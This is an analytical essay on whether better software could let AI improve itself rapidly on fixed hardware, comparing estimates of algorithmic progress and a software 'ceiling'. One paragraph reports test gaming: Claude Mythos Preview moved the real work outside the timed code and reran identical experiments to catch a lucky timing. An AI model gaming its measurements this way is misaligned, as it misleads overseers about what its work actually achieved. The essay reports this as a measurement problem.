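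*GPT-5.5 Arrives*, a 2026 report on besthub.dev, describes gains of a similar size. It says that OpenAI let GPT-5.5 rewrite the code that runs it, and that text generation became more than 20 per cent faster, a gain of about 0.08 orders of magnitude. The account is second-hand, so the figure deserves some caution.

Cannell uses the history of video games to argue that people find most such gains without AI. Every few years a new generation of hardware arrived, and programmers such as John Carmack soon found out what it could do. Cannell thinks no engineer will ever get a modern game engine to run on an Atari console. The comparison is fair for AI training, where a few per cent more speed is worth a great deal of money. It is weaker for ordinary business software, whose makers often accept slower programs to save programmers' time.

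### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic tests its Claude models by giving them code that trains a small language model and asking them to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 16.5x, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 34x, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

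Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the report that accompanied the model's release, describes the starting code as a "CPU-only" implementation. It runs on an ordinary processor, without the GPUs or specialised AI chips used in frontier training, so it avoids most of the difficulty of keeping thousands of chips busy. If the arithmetic stays the same, a program that becomes 52 times faster must have started below 2 per cent of the machine's peak speed. Under the same condition, a frontier training run already at 40 per cent of peak could become at most 2.5 times faster.

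Anthropic says much the same in a footnote, warning that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code could be improved and isn't a real-world training speedup. The company considers it more informative to compare models with each other and with people. On that reading, the test is good evidence that AI systems have become very fast performance engineers, but little evidence of how much more performance can be found.

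Speedups were even larger on the kernel task in the same set of tests. Claude Opus 4 made a kernel 73 times faster in its best run. Claude Mythos Preview's best run achieved a 399-fold speedup, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 190-fold with the standard tools and 427-fold with an experimental set. These are among the largest speedups from AI-written low-level code reported in 2026, but a kernel that can be made 427 times faster must have started below a quarter of one per cent of the chip's peak performance.

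Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also estimates that a person would need about one hour to reach a 4x speedup on the kernel task, eight hours to reach 200x and forty hours to reach 300x. The seven hours after the first bring a further factor of 50, and the next thirty-two bring only 1.5. Gains shrink sharply after the early work, even when the starting code is slow enough to leave a lot of room for improvement.

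Speed is also harder to measure than it looks. In the training task, Mythos Preview sometimes moved the real work into a function outside the timed part, so the timer measured only a lookup. Anthropic excluded those runs. On a separate optimisation job, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Its typical time was 7.58 microseconds, and it recorded 7.473 as a new best, a difference of 1.4 per cent. When the remaining gains are that small, a system that improves itself may have trouble distinguishing real improvements from measurement noise.

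Anthropic no longer relies on these tests because recent models exceed the best human results on many of them, and it didn't run them on Claude Mythos 5.1, according to that model's September 2026 system card. The company saw no sustained doubling of its pace of AI research that it could attribute to AI. It would very likely have noticed a fiftyfold cut in the cost of frontier training. The card also includes results from METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR gave Mythos 5.1 a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and the model did markedly better than its recent predecessors. But contestants may change the learning method as well as the code, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of better code.

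Fast engineering could still help a takeoff by bringing each new learning method close to the chip's peak speed sooner, even though it doesn't raise that peak. A new method often starts with slow code, which can hide its advantage until someone writes good kernels for it. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising a kernel from months to days.

### How many orders of magnitude remain

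Multiplying the separate gains gives a generous upper limit for training. Raising utilisation from 40 to 100 per cent makes training 2.5 times faster, moving from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed on chips that support it, and two-in-four sparsity doubles it again. Together these give a 10-fold gain, or one OOM. A developer who still trains in 16 bits could gain 20-fold, or 1.3 OOM.

In practice, the combined speedup is smaller than the product of these factors, because a higher peak speed helps only while the chip is calculating. Suppose a training run spends 40 per cent of its time on arithmetic at full speed and 60 per cent waiting for memory, the network or other chips. If lower precision and sparsity make the arithmetic four times faster and the waiting stays the same, the total time falls from 1 to 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, a speedup of 1.4. If engineers also halve the waiting, the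 total time falls to 0.4, a speedup of 2.5. Lower precision already cuts some of the waiting, because numbers with fewer bits take less time to move.

Better software could speed up well-tuned training by perhaps 0.3 to 0.7 OOM, and by about one OOM at most. Text generation could gain somewhat more where utilisation is low. Poorly tuned code can gain several OOM, but the developers closest to a takeoff have the strongest reasons not to run such code on their largest clusters.

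Running the same model ten times faster on the same chip would supply 3.3 of the 13.3 doublings in four orders of magnitude. An AI that achieved this entire speedup in its first week would still need ten more doublings, which would have to come from methods that need fewer operations.

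## How far learning algorithms could improve

In a takeoff of four OOM, faster code could supply a factor of ten at most, so better learning algorithms would have to supply at least a factor of 1,000. Whether that is possible depends on the software ceiling, the largest factor by which better software could multiply effective compute on fixed hardware. Forethought puts the ceiling at about 12 OOM, a factor of a trillion. Cannell sees room for "perhaps a few" OOM, and thinks AI will use up much of that before it reaches human level.

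### Matching the brain

Forethought starts with brain-lifetime compute, the amount of computation a human brain uses to learn up to adulthood. If a brain performs the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP per second and this learning takes 30 years, or about 1e9 seconds, the total is roughly 1e24 FLOP. Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress by comparing AI systems with the brain, uses the same figure.

The estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second is less certain than the 30 years, because it depends on how much arithmetic it takes to match each signal between neurons. Cannell thinks a GPU might need 1e16 FLOP per second to do the work of the brain's synapses, because most synapses are silent at any moment and a GPU does the arithmetic for those too. He estimates that a brain's worth of training on GPUs would take 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP, which puts Forethought's figure at the bottom of his range.

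Forethought also needs a figure for the training compute of a human-level AI. Nobody knows this figure, so Forethought uses 1e29 FLOP, its projection for a model two generations after GPT-4. It calls this hypothetical model GPT-6, but it was writing in March 2025, before OpenAI released a system of that name. The projection assumes that training compute will grow by about the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch estimates that GPT-2 took 1.9e21 FLOP to train and GPT-4 took 2.1e25, about 11,000 times as much. Multiplying by that factor again gives 2.3e29 FLOP.

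Dividing 1e29 by 1e24 gives 100,000, or 5 orders of magnitude. The comparison is fair only if the model and the brain are equally good once they have learned, so Forethought assumes that an operation in the trained model is as useful as one in a brain. It acknowledges that the real model could be better or worse.

For GPT-4, the same division gives a factor of 21, or 1.3 OOM. If the brain's equivalent is Cannell's upper figure of 1e26, GPT-4's training used only a fifth as much computation as a brain. This comparison doesn't measure the gap either, because GPT-4 couldn't do a human researcher's job. Developers have trained larger models since, and every tenfold increase in training computation adds one OOM to the ratio. A run of 1e27 FLOP would be three OOM above a brain figure of 1e24.

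The 5 OOM figure therefore depends heavily on how much computation the first human-level AI uses. If AI reaches human level early, with a fairly small training run, its learning will already be quite efficient, leaving less room for a takeoff. Suppose the first human-level AI trained on 1e29 FLOP. An improvement of four OOM would let a new model reach the same ability with 1e25 FLOP, which is still ten times what a brain uses, so the whole takeoff would not require algorithms more efficient than human learning. If the first human-level AI trained on 1e26 FLOP instead, the first two OOM would bring it level with the brain, and the other two would require algorithms 100 times as efficient as the brain's.

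The brain shows that neurons can learn efficiently, but that doesn't quite show that GPUs can. A GPU has far less memory relative to its speed than the brain does, and Cannell's upper figure allows for a hundredfold loss when a GPU does the brain's work. That would remove two of Forethought's five orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden also note in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, which a takeoff on existing chips can't do.

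The 1e24 figure also excludes evolution's search for a brain that learns well. The human genome contains about 1e9 bits, or 125 megabytes, so whatever evolution found has to fit in a fairly small file. But researchers, human or AI, still have to find something equally good.

### Better than the brain

The larger part of Forethought's total, 4 to 10 OOM, is for learning more efficiently than people do. It comes from Davidson and Houlden, who listed possible improvements and guessed a range for each. Five of them are:

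| Improvement over human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Better data, including demonstrations of superhuman work | 3–300× |
| Algorithms that a brain's physical structure rules out | 3–100× |
| More of whatever makes some people abler than others | 3–10× |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3–30× |
| Communication between AIs that is faster and richer than language | 3–10× |

The low ends of the ranges multiply to 243 and the high ends to 90 million, or about 2.4 to 8 orders of magnitude. Most of the rest comes from two observations about how people learn. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, while an AI could study all day. And by AI developers' standards, the brain gets far too little experience for its size.

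Those standards come from experiments with language models. As training compute grows, a developer gets the best model by increasing the size of the network and the amount of training data in roughly equal proportion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who also work at Forethought, estimates that a brain would need about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides to meet this standard. If the rule holds for brains, a designer with the same amount of compute would do better with a network a hundredth of the size, trained on a hundred times the data.

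Developers already try to balance their models this way. So if undertraining makes the brain learn less efficiently, and language models still learn 5 OOM less efficiently than the brain, their learning rules must be more than 5 OOM worse than the brain's. To get this gain, an AI would have to find rules as good as the brain's and supply the extra data. Davidson and Houlden warn that generating enough good data could take a lot of compute.

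The high ends of all their ranges came to 14 orders of magnitude. They reduced this to 10, partly because 14 seemed extreme and partly because some of the gains may overlap. When a reader asked why the range for fundamental improvements stopped at 30 rather than 300 or 3 million, Davidson agreed that this part of the estimate was especially ungrounded and that the real uncertainty was wider than his range. He had interviewed people about possible gains, asked them to guess the sizes, and had others review the results.

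Adding 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to the first 5 gives 9 to 15, and Forethought's 12 is the midpoint. I would put little weight on it, since both ends are guesses. The guesses are still somewhat informative, because Davidson's interviews turned up several large improvements over the brain when they could have turned up none.

Davidson and Houlden say that 12 OOM of improvement means higher ability from a fixed amount of training, and that the room for reducing the computation used in training could be much smaller. The 12 OOM can't mean training a human-level AI with a trillionth of the computation, because a trillionth of 1e29 FLOP is 1e17, which the brain performs in 100 seconds. With 12 OOM of improvement, a run of 1e29 FLOP would produce what today's methods would produce with 1e41. Nobody has trained anything within many orders of magnitude of that, so it is a guess that ability would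 keep rising with effective compute up to that level.

### Estimates with the same ingredients

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people. A footnote derives this figure from the same 1e24 and projected 1e29, so it isn't independent support for the first 5 OOM. The figure describes the hypothetical model, and the models of early 2025 were much closer to the brain in training compute. They claim only that the best algorithms would probably be far more than ten times as efficient as the brain. Their scenario for rapid progress uses 9 OOM of algorithmic improvement over a decade.

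Davidson and Houlden's model starts from an AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company. They assume it is trained with 1e28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch thought the largest developer could use for training by 2030. That is 4 orders of magnitude more compute than a human brain uses to learn, though they allow for a gap of 2 to 6.

| Estimate | OOM to match human learning | OOM beyond it | Total OOM |
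|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 5 | 4–10 | 9–15 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2–6 | 4–10 | 6–16 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 5 | far more than 1 | far more than 6 |
| Forethought's method applied to GPT-4 | 1.3 | 4–10 | 5.3–11.3 |

All four rows use the same figure for brain-lifetime compute, and three use the same guesses about what lies beyond it, so their agreement is almost no extra evidence for any one of them.

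The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In the model's last stage, progress levels off at "the limits of intelligence". AIs reach superintelligence before that, when their lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. In some simulations they improve themselves to that level within months, while in others self-improvement fizzles out and they need more compute to get there. So even this group, which takes a fast takeoff seriously, doesn't assume that software on fixed hardware will be enough.

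Forethought's limit of 100 times, which also appears in discussions of these forecasts, applies to the speed of progress rather than the total. It means AI could advance at most about 100 times as fast as it has recently. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so at the maximum speed it would grow by four orders of magnitude in about two weeks. A commenter contrasted this limit with a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures, in which AI speeds up AI research a millionfold.

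A takeoff may stall before it reaches the ceiling, even if the ceiling is high. If progress is equally likely to stall at any doubling on the way up, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose for illustration, a 12-OOM ceiling gives an expected gain of 6 OOM and a 5-OOM ceiling gives 2.5. Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. One of Cannell's readers, who expected AI to start improving itself within a few years, guessed that software would yield 1 to 3 OOM before slow hardware changes became necessary.

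### Cannell's argument from evolution

Cannell bases his low estimate on the searching already done. Evolution has tried out circuits for intelligence for hundreds of millions of years and has arrived at similar solutions in distant lineages. AI researchers then searched much faster and, in his view, found the same solution, neural networks that learn by approximate Bayesian inference (adjusting their expectations in light of evidence). A far better design would have to be fully general, radically different and so isolated that both searches missed it. It would also have to run well on chips that engineers increasingly build for current neural networks. Cannell thinks each year of smooth progress makes such a design less likely.

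Evolution and AI research both arrived at neural networks. This is evidence that a much better design is not easy to reach, since one of them would probably have found it by now. But neural networks are a very broad category that includes both the brain and GPT-4, and according to Forethought, its members can differ in efficiency by many orders of magnitude. Efficiency could therefore improve by four orders of magnitude without a radically different design.

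Evolution and AI researchers also searched under different constraints. A synapse adjusts itself using only what happens near it, whereas the standard training method for AI adjusts every weight according to its effect on the final answer. Language models routinely use the same weights in several places at once, which a brain can't do. A brain's signals are also slow and have to travel physical distances. So if no brain could have run an algorithm, evolution's failure to find it is little evidence that it doesn't exist. Researchers have been free of these constraints, but they have only recently had computers large enough to test such algorithms at scale.

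Humans may also be a poor guide to how good learning algorithms can get, because they were the first species on Earth able to do science. Science began as soon as brains were good enough for it, so human brains may be far from the best possible, as the first aeroplane that could take off was.

Cannell's example of game consoles, which programmers soon used to the full, applies to new algorithms as well as to faster code. He says a new console partly resets the search for better algorithms, because the best use of a faster machine is often a new algorithm rather than a faster version of the old one. A takeoff on fixed hardware would have no such resets. Davidson and Houlden make a similar adjustment, because some past progress in AI came from being the first to try ideas at each new scale of hardware, and that source of progress runs out when the hardware stops growing.

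Game consoles are only weak evidence against a fast takeoff, though. If people can exhaust a machine's potential in a few years, AI researchers who work a hundred times faster might do it in a couple of weeks. The result would then depend on how much potential there is, which can't be inferred from consoles.

### Einstein and the chimpanzee

Readers of Cannell's essay replied with two comparisons between brains, the simpler of which is between people. Einstein contributed vastly more to physics than an average person could have, with a brain of about the same size, so the difference came from how his brain worked or what it had learned. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue from citations and salaries that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, though brain size and years of education vary only modestly. They also mention a 1999 chess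 game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves with advice from four world-class players.

Cannell accepts that some programmers are ten times as productive as others. He attributes this partly to ability and partly to the compounding effects of an early start and long, focused practice. But he sees a plateau at the top, even among the roughly 100 billion people who have lived. He doesn't think John von Neumann was ten times as good as Einstein, or that either would have been ten times as good as the best programmer. He has suggested that people differ in intelligence because of harmful mutations. If so, a genius has a brain with unusually few faults, and there may be little room for improvement beyond that. The reader who brought up Einstein answered that helpful mutations may spread slowly, or that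 evolution may have traded intelligence against something else. In either case, brains better than any so far would be possible.

Davidson and Houlden use this variation to estimate, roughly, that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would then take 3.3 doublings, or only a factor of ten. That is one OOM of the software ceiling, yet a person 100 points above the best scientists would be unlike anyone who has lived, and might be worth a great many of them. If the conversion is anywhere near right, human variation is weak evidence for a high ceiling but decent evidence that a takeoff could need fewer than the four OOM used here.

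Scientific output exaggerates differences in ability. If a discovery requires six qualities, such as motivation and creativity, and output is proportional to all six multiplied together, a person who has 50 per cent more of each produces about 11 times as much.

The comparison with chimpanzees challenges Cannell's whole argument. One reader asked why humans outstripped other animals so completely if brains are already about as efficient as they can be. Either animal brains are inefficient, in which case the reader wanted to know what makes human brains different, or efficiency doesn't predict what a brain can achieve.

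Cannell argues that humans have ordinary primate brains, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer, and that language explains why they can do more than other primates. People pass on their knowledge, so each generation starts from what earlier ones learned, whereas a chimpanzee's knowledge dies with it. He thinks this transition happens only once. AI systems learn from human writing, so they start after it has already happened.

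His readers doubted that such a transition happens only once. People had fire, stone tools and probably language long before farming, and the industrial revolution came later still, with no change in the brain. Language also transmits knowledge badly, and much of what a great scientist knows is lost at death. An AI can copy everything it has learned to another machine exactly, which could be a further transition of the same kind and requires no new chips. A thousand copies on fixed hardware would have to share the same computation, but none of them would have to spend it learning what another already knows.

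The chimpanzee comparison also mixes hardware with software. Human brains are four times as large, which is 0.6 OOM of extra hardware, and human childhood lasts longer. The rest of the difference in ability comes from culture, which is a kind of training data, and from changes in the brain's design. Only the design changes would count as a better algorithm, and nobody knows how much they contributed. The comparison still shows that a modest change in a brain can have enormous consequences if it allows knowledge to accumulate.

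### Long chains of steps

Neurons are too slow to run algorithms that need long chains of steps, each depending on the one before, but chips are fast enough. Yudkowsky has used this to argue that a mind could surpass the brain with much less computation.

Cannell replies that such chains of sequential steps leave most of a chip's capacity unused. In one clock cycle, a large chip can perform one step of a sequential program or perhaps hundreds of thousands of low-precision operations in parallel. On that estimate, a sequential method must need about 100,000 times fewer operations than a parallel one to be faster. Some sequential methods, such as those for exact arithmetic, easily save that much, but no known method does so for recognising a face or predicting the next word.

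Go is a mixed case. Yudkowsky cited AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the game and soon surpassed every human, as a sign of how far software could outdo the brain. Cannell points out that it did so by playing far more games than any person could, on 5,000 specialised chips. He adds that Go is so simple that a small, fast network suits it better than a brain. But as one reader objected, the strongest Go programs combine a network with a search through sequences of future moves, which a person can do only slowly and for a few lines of play.

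Language models now do something comparable when they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2023 analysis in which Villalobos and Atkinson compared several ways of using more computation on each answer. They concluded that each technique can cut training compute by about one order of magnitude if the compute used to run the model rises by somewhat more than one. A developer with fixed hardware can therefore shift computation from training to running the model. An estimate of total software gains can't count this as a tenfold improvement, because each answer then takes more computation.

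### Problems that grow exponentially

Even a large gain in effective compute might achieve little if the problems that matter become harder too quickly. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made this argument against a hard takeoff, using the example of computational chemistry. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computation than in the 1950s, but the work is still hard because the computation required grows faster than the size of the molecule. The quickest and least accurate methods take four times as long when the molecule doubles in size, and the time needed for exact methods grows exponentially.

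Suppose a computer can just manage a problem of size 100 in the time available. The table gives the largest problem it could manage with more effective compute:

| Work needed for size n | With 1,000 times more | With a trillion times more |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to n | 100,000 | 1e14 |
| Proportional to n² | about 3,200 | 1e8 |
| Proportional to n³ | 1,000 | 1e6 |
| Proportional to 2ⁿ | 110 | 140 |

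In the last row, making the machine 1,000 times faster raises n by only 10, because 2 to the power 10 is about 1,000. Forethought's entire 12 orders of magnitude would raise it by 40. If designing a better AI were a problem of this kind, the software ceiling would hardly matter.

Naam thinks even the n² row is enough to prevent a runaway. He argues that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do twice the work, but if difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, it could build a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The successor would be about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI that designed it. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out that this can't be literally right, since the AI could produce an equally intelligent successor almost effortlessly by copying itself. Gwern thinks the sensible version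 of the argument is that each further unit of intelligence takes more computation than the last. That would slow progress, but the AI could still end up far above human level.

Gwern's main objection is that the exponential figures usually describe solving the worst case exactly, which practical work seldom requires. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities, a standard hard problem, quickly becomes infeasible in the worst case as cities are added. Yet people have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 per cent of the best possible length. Another standard problem is to find values that satisfy many logical conditions at once. A planning program described in 2012 solved one with 1.46 million variables and more than 141 million conditions, because problems that arise in practice tend to be much easier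 than the worst cases.

People can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. Naam used protein folding as an example of exponential difficulty. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately by learning from shapes biologists had already worked out, without simulating the physics. Gwern's examples include warehouse robots, which have poor vision but work well when someone paints lines or sticks barcodes on the floor.

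Approximating a problem or solving an easier version of it provides the kind of gain a takeoff on fixed hardware needs, because it reduces computation without new chips. The route-finding results show that such a gain can be far larger than 12 OOM when the old method is exponential. They don't show that AI training could still improve that much, since training already relies on approximation throughout. Changing the environment to suit a machine, such as by painting lines on a warehouse floor, helps less because someone has to do the work, and a week is little time for it.

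Gwern adds that an AI can overcome diminishing returns by acquiring more computers, and criticises Naam for assuming fixed resources. But Naam's assumption is about right for a takeoff that lasts a week. Gwern's essay also uses evidence from animals. A human has 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and Gwern argues that each added neuron probably helped less than the one before, yet humans took over the planet. This is good evidence that diminishing returns can still lead to dominance, but humans got there with more neurons, and a takeoff on existing chips would have to happen without more hardware.

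Gwern's last reply is that a small advantage can be enough to win reliably. In 2016 the best chess program, Komodo, had a rating 476 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. At that gap, Komodo would be expected to win about 94 per cent of games against him and 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Yet both players face the same exponentially growing tree of moves, and neither can search more than a tiny fraction of it. An AI that looked only slightly further ahead than people in research or business might win about as reliably, so a takeoff could be dangerous even if it fell well short of four orders of magnitude.

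## How fast learning algorithms have improved so far

Researchers can roughly measure how fast learning algorithms have improved so far, whereas estimates of the software ceiling are mostly guesses. They fix a level of performance, such as a test score, and track how much computation developers need to reach it. In the best-known estimates for language models, that amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a 10,000-fold improvement would take 2.2 to 8.4 years.

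### Fitting lines to released models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, was long the standard source for the rate of improvement. They fitted a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each model's error at predicting text to the size of its network, the amount of training text and the date. They found that the computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year, which later writers round to three. This figure covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later training that teaches it to follow instructions or reason.

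The figure is well known but uncertain. With updated data, its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any one time, which Ho calls clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could bias the estimate substantially in either direction.

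Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues took a different approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They put the results of many tests on a single scale of capability and assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

In this model, k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the software. One method estimated k from twelve of Meta's Llama models, then calculated b for the other models and tracked how it rose. The estimated improvement was about 6 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50 depending on which Llama generation was used to estimate k. A second method, which drew lines directly through the models that reached a given capability, gave a central estimate of 10 times a year and a range of 2 to 400.

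The highest of the well-known figures comes from the same line-drawing method. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reported it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher used about 80 models from 2023 to 2025, with their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks and Epoch's estimates of their training compute. For each of a dozen score levels, Scher fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the lines gave 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

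Individual lines ranged from a twofold gain a year to a 30,000-fold one. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of computation to train. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less computation, and Scher grants that nobody improved algorithms tenfold in that week. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and one large Llama model. He withdrew the objection after Scher reran the analysis without them and got the same median and an average of 44. Shah still thinks the method overestimates progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, but he agrees that three times a year is too low for what Scher measured. Scher's best guess is 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

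Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects lower figures as input to a model of self-sustaining AI research:

- The computation needed to run open models at a fixed score on a science test fell 3.2 times a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware.
- The text-prediction figure from Ho and Besiroglu's data is 2.7 times a year.
- The computation needed to train a program to recognise images at a fixed accuracy fell 2.5 times a year.
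- Improvements that help equally at every scale of training came to only 1.1 times a year.

Tadepalli gives the first of these half the weight, because the computing power needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. The pooled estimate is a 2.5-fold improvement per year, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.5 to 7.5.

### Catching up and moving ahead

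The estimates of sixty times a year and three times a year could both be right. Scher measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less computation. A hard takeoff depends on frontier progress, meaning how much more capable the best model becomes with the same computation. Frontier progress is harder to observe. Measuring it directly since 2012 would require training a model with 2012 methods and today's computation, which nobody has paid to do.

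Catching up is easier in some ways. Followers know that the goal is achievable and often know roughly how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability and needed only about 3 per cent of its training computation. The 3 per cent excludes the computation used to train the larger model, so it doesn't show a thirtyfold gain in overall efficiency.

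Ho points out in an article for Epoch AI that a developer whose best model took 1e25 FLOP to train can use distillation to match that model with less compute, but not to build a better one with another 1e25 FLOP. Distillation would still be useful in a takeoff, since a smaller version of a human-level AI could run as more copies on the same chips. It couldn't take the copies far beyond human level, because there would be no model that capable for them to imitate.

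Some of the catch-up gain also comes from moving computation out of training and into use. To check the trend, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training computation. At that pace, the training computation needed would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it costs more to run despite being smaller.

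For a takeoff, then, a 16-fold to 60-fold improvement per year is closer to an upper bound than a central estimate. Ho's best guess for software progress of all kinds, including gains from the later phases of training, is about 10-fold per year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

### Better data

Even a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two models' designs are fairly similar, and suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the same case in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

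For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han chose one public collection of text and one published recipe (the network design and training procedure) for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of the two, using up to 1e19 FLOP per model. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and replacing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes cut it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 per year.

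Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same scrape of the web. Progress from better selection must eventually run out, unless text written by AI can take its place. It may also help large models less, since they have room to absorb mediocre text along with the good. But it suits automation, because a researcher can filter the text in a new way, train a small model on it and see whether the score improves. Patel and Han mention Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do this.

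### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual inventions behind the about 22,000-fold progress from 2012 to 2023 that Ho and Besiroglu had measured. They started with a small, modern Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They swapped its parts for older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error.

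They tested five kinds of change:

- *Normalisation* keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. Better versions gave a gain of less than twofold.
- *The optimiser* is the rule for adjusting the weights during training. It also gave less than twofold.
- *The activation function* determines how each artificial neuron responds to its input. The gain was small.
- *Positional encoding* tells the network where each word stands in the text. The gain was small here too.
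- *The learning-rate schedule* sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training. The common schedules performed almost equally well.

The gains also overlapped. The changes Gundlach and colleagues tested included the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. Multiplying all the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Published estimates for three things they didn't test, including better data, raised the total to about 76-fold. That left a factor of 290 unexplained.

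Most of the missing factor appeared when they trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. Each network's error falls towards a floor that no model can get below, and the part above the floor follows

excess error = A × C^(−α)

where C is the training computation and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the Transformer's error falls faster as computation grows. To match a Transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, and ten times as much computation makes it about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a lenient error target and 29-fold at a stricter one.

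Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for the training computation of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3e22 FLOP | Share of the orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

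Before the change in the second row, developers increased the size of the network too quickly relative to the amount of training data, a mistake that wastes more compute in larger training runs. Together, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the progress.

This estimate extrapolates several orders of magnitude beyond the data from small experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million weights. If the gap between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total in either case.

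*Algorithmic progress in language models* provides some evidence the other way. It tested formulas in which the exponents change over time and reports that such changes contributed very little. But it used released models, which grew steadily larger over time, so it is hard to tell the effect of a later date from the effect of a larger training run. Gundlach and colleagues varied size and design separately, which makes their result more informative despite the small scale.

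### Progress when the hardware stays the same

The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If developers kept using one Transformer design and only trained it with that growing amount of computation, its efficiency relative to the LSTM would rise by about 63 per cent a year without any new invention, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would stay the same. Any part of the historical rate of improvement that came from such growth would disappear in a takeoff on fixed hardware.

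The improvements that don't depend on scale gave a factor of 2.6 in eleven years, or about 9 per cent a year. Tadepalli's figure of 1.1 comes from this rate. At that pace, four orders of magnitude would take about a century.

That is probably too pessimistic. A developer on the verge of a takeoff would already have enormous computing power, so a design that works best at large scale would deliver its full benefit immediately. If a laboratory had had 1.3e22 FLOP for a training run in 2012, it could have gained a factor of 352 by switching from LSTMs to early Transformers, without adding hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that scale-dependent improvements can produce a larger gain at a fixed compute budget when that budget is larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats such improvements as part of a plausible argument either for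 or against a software intelligence explosion.

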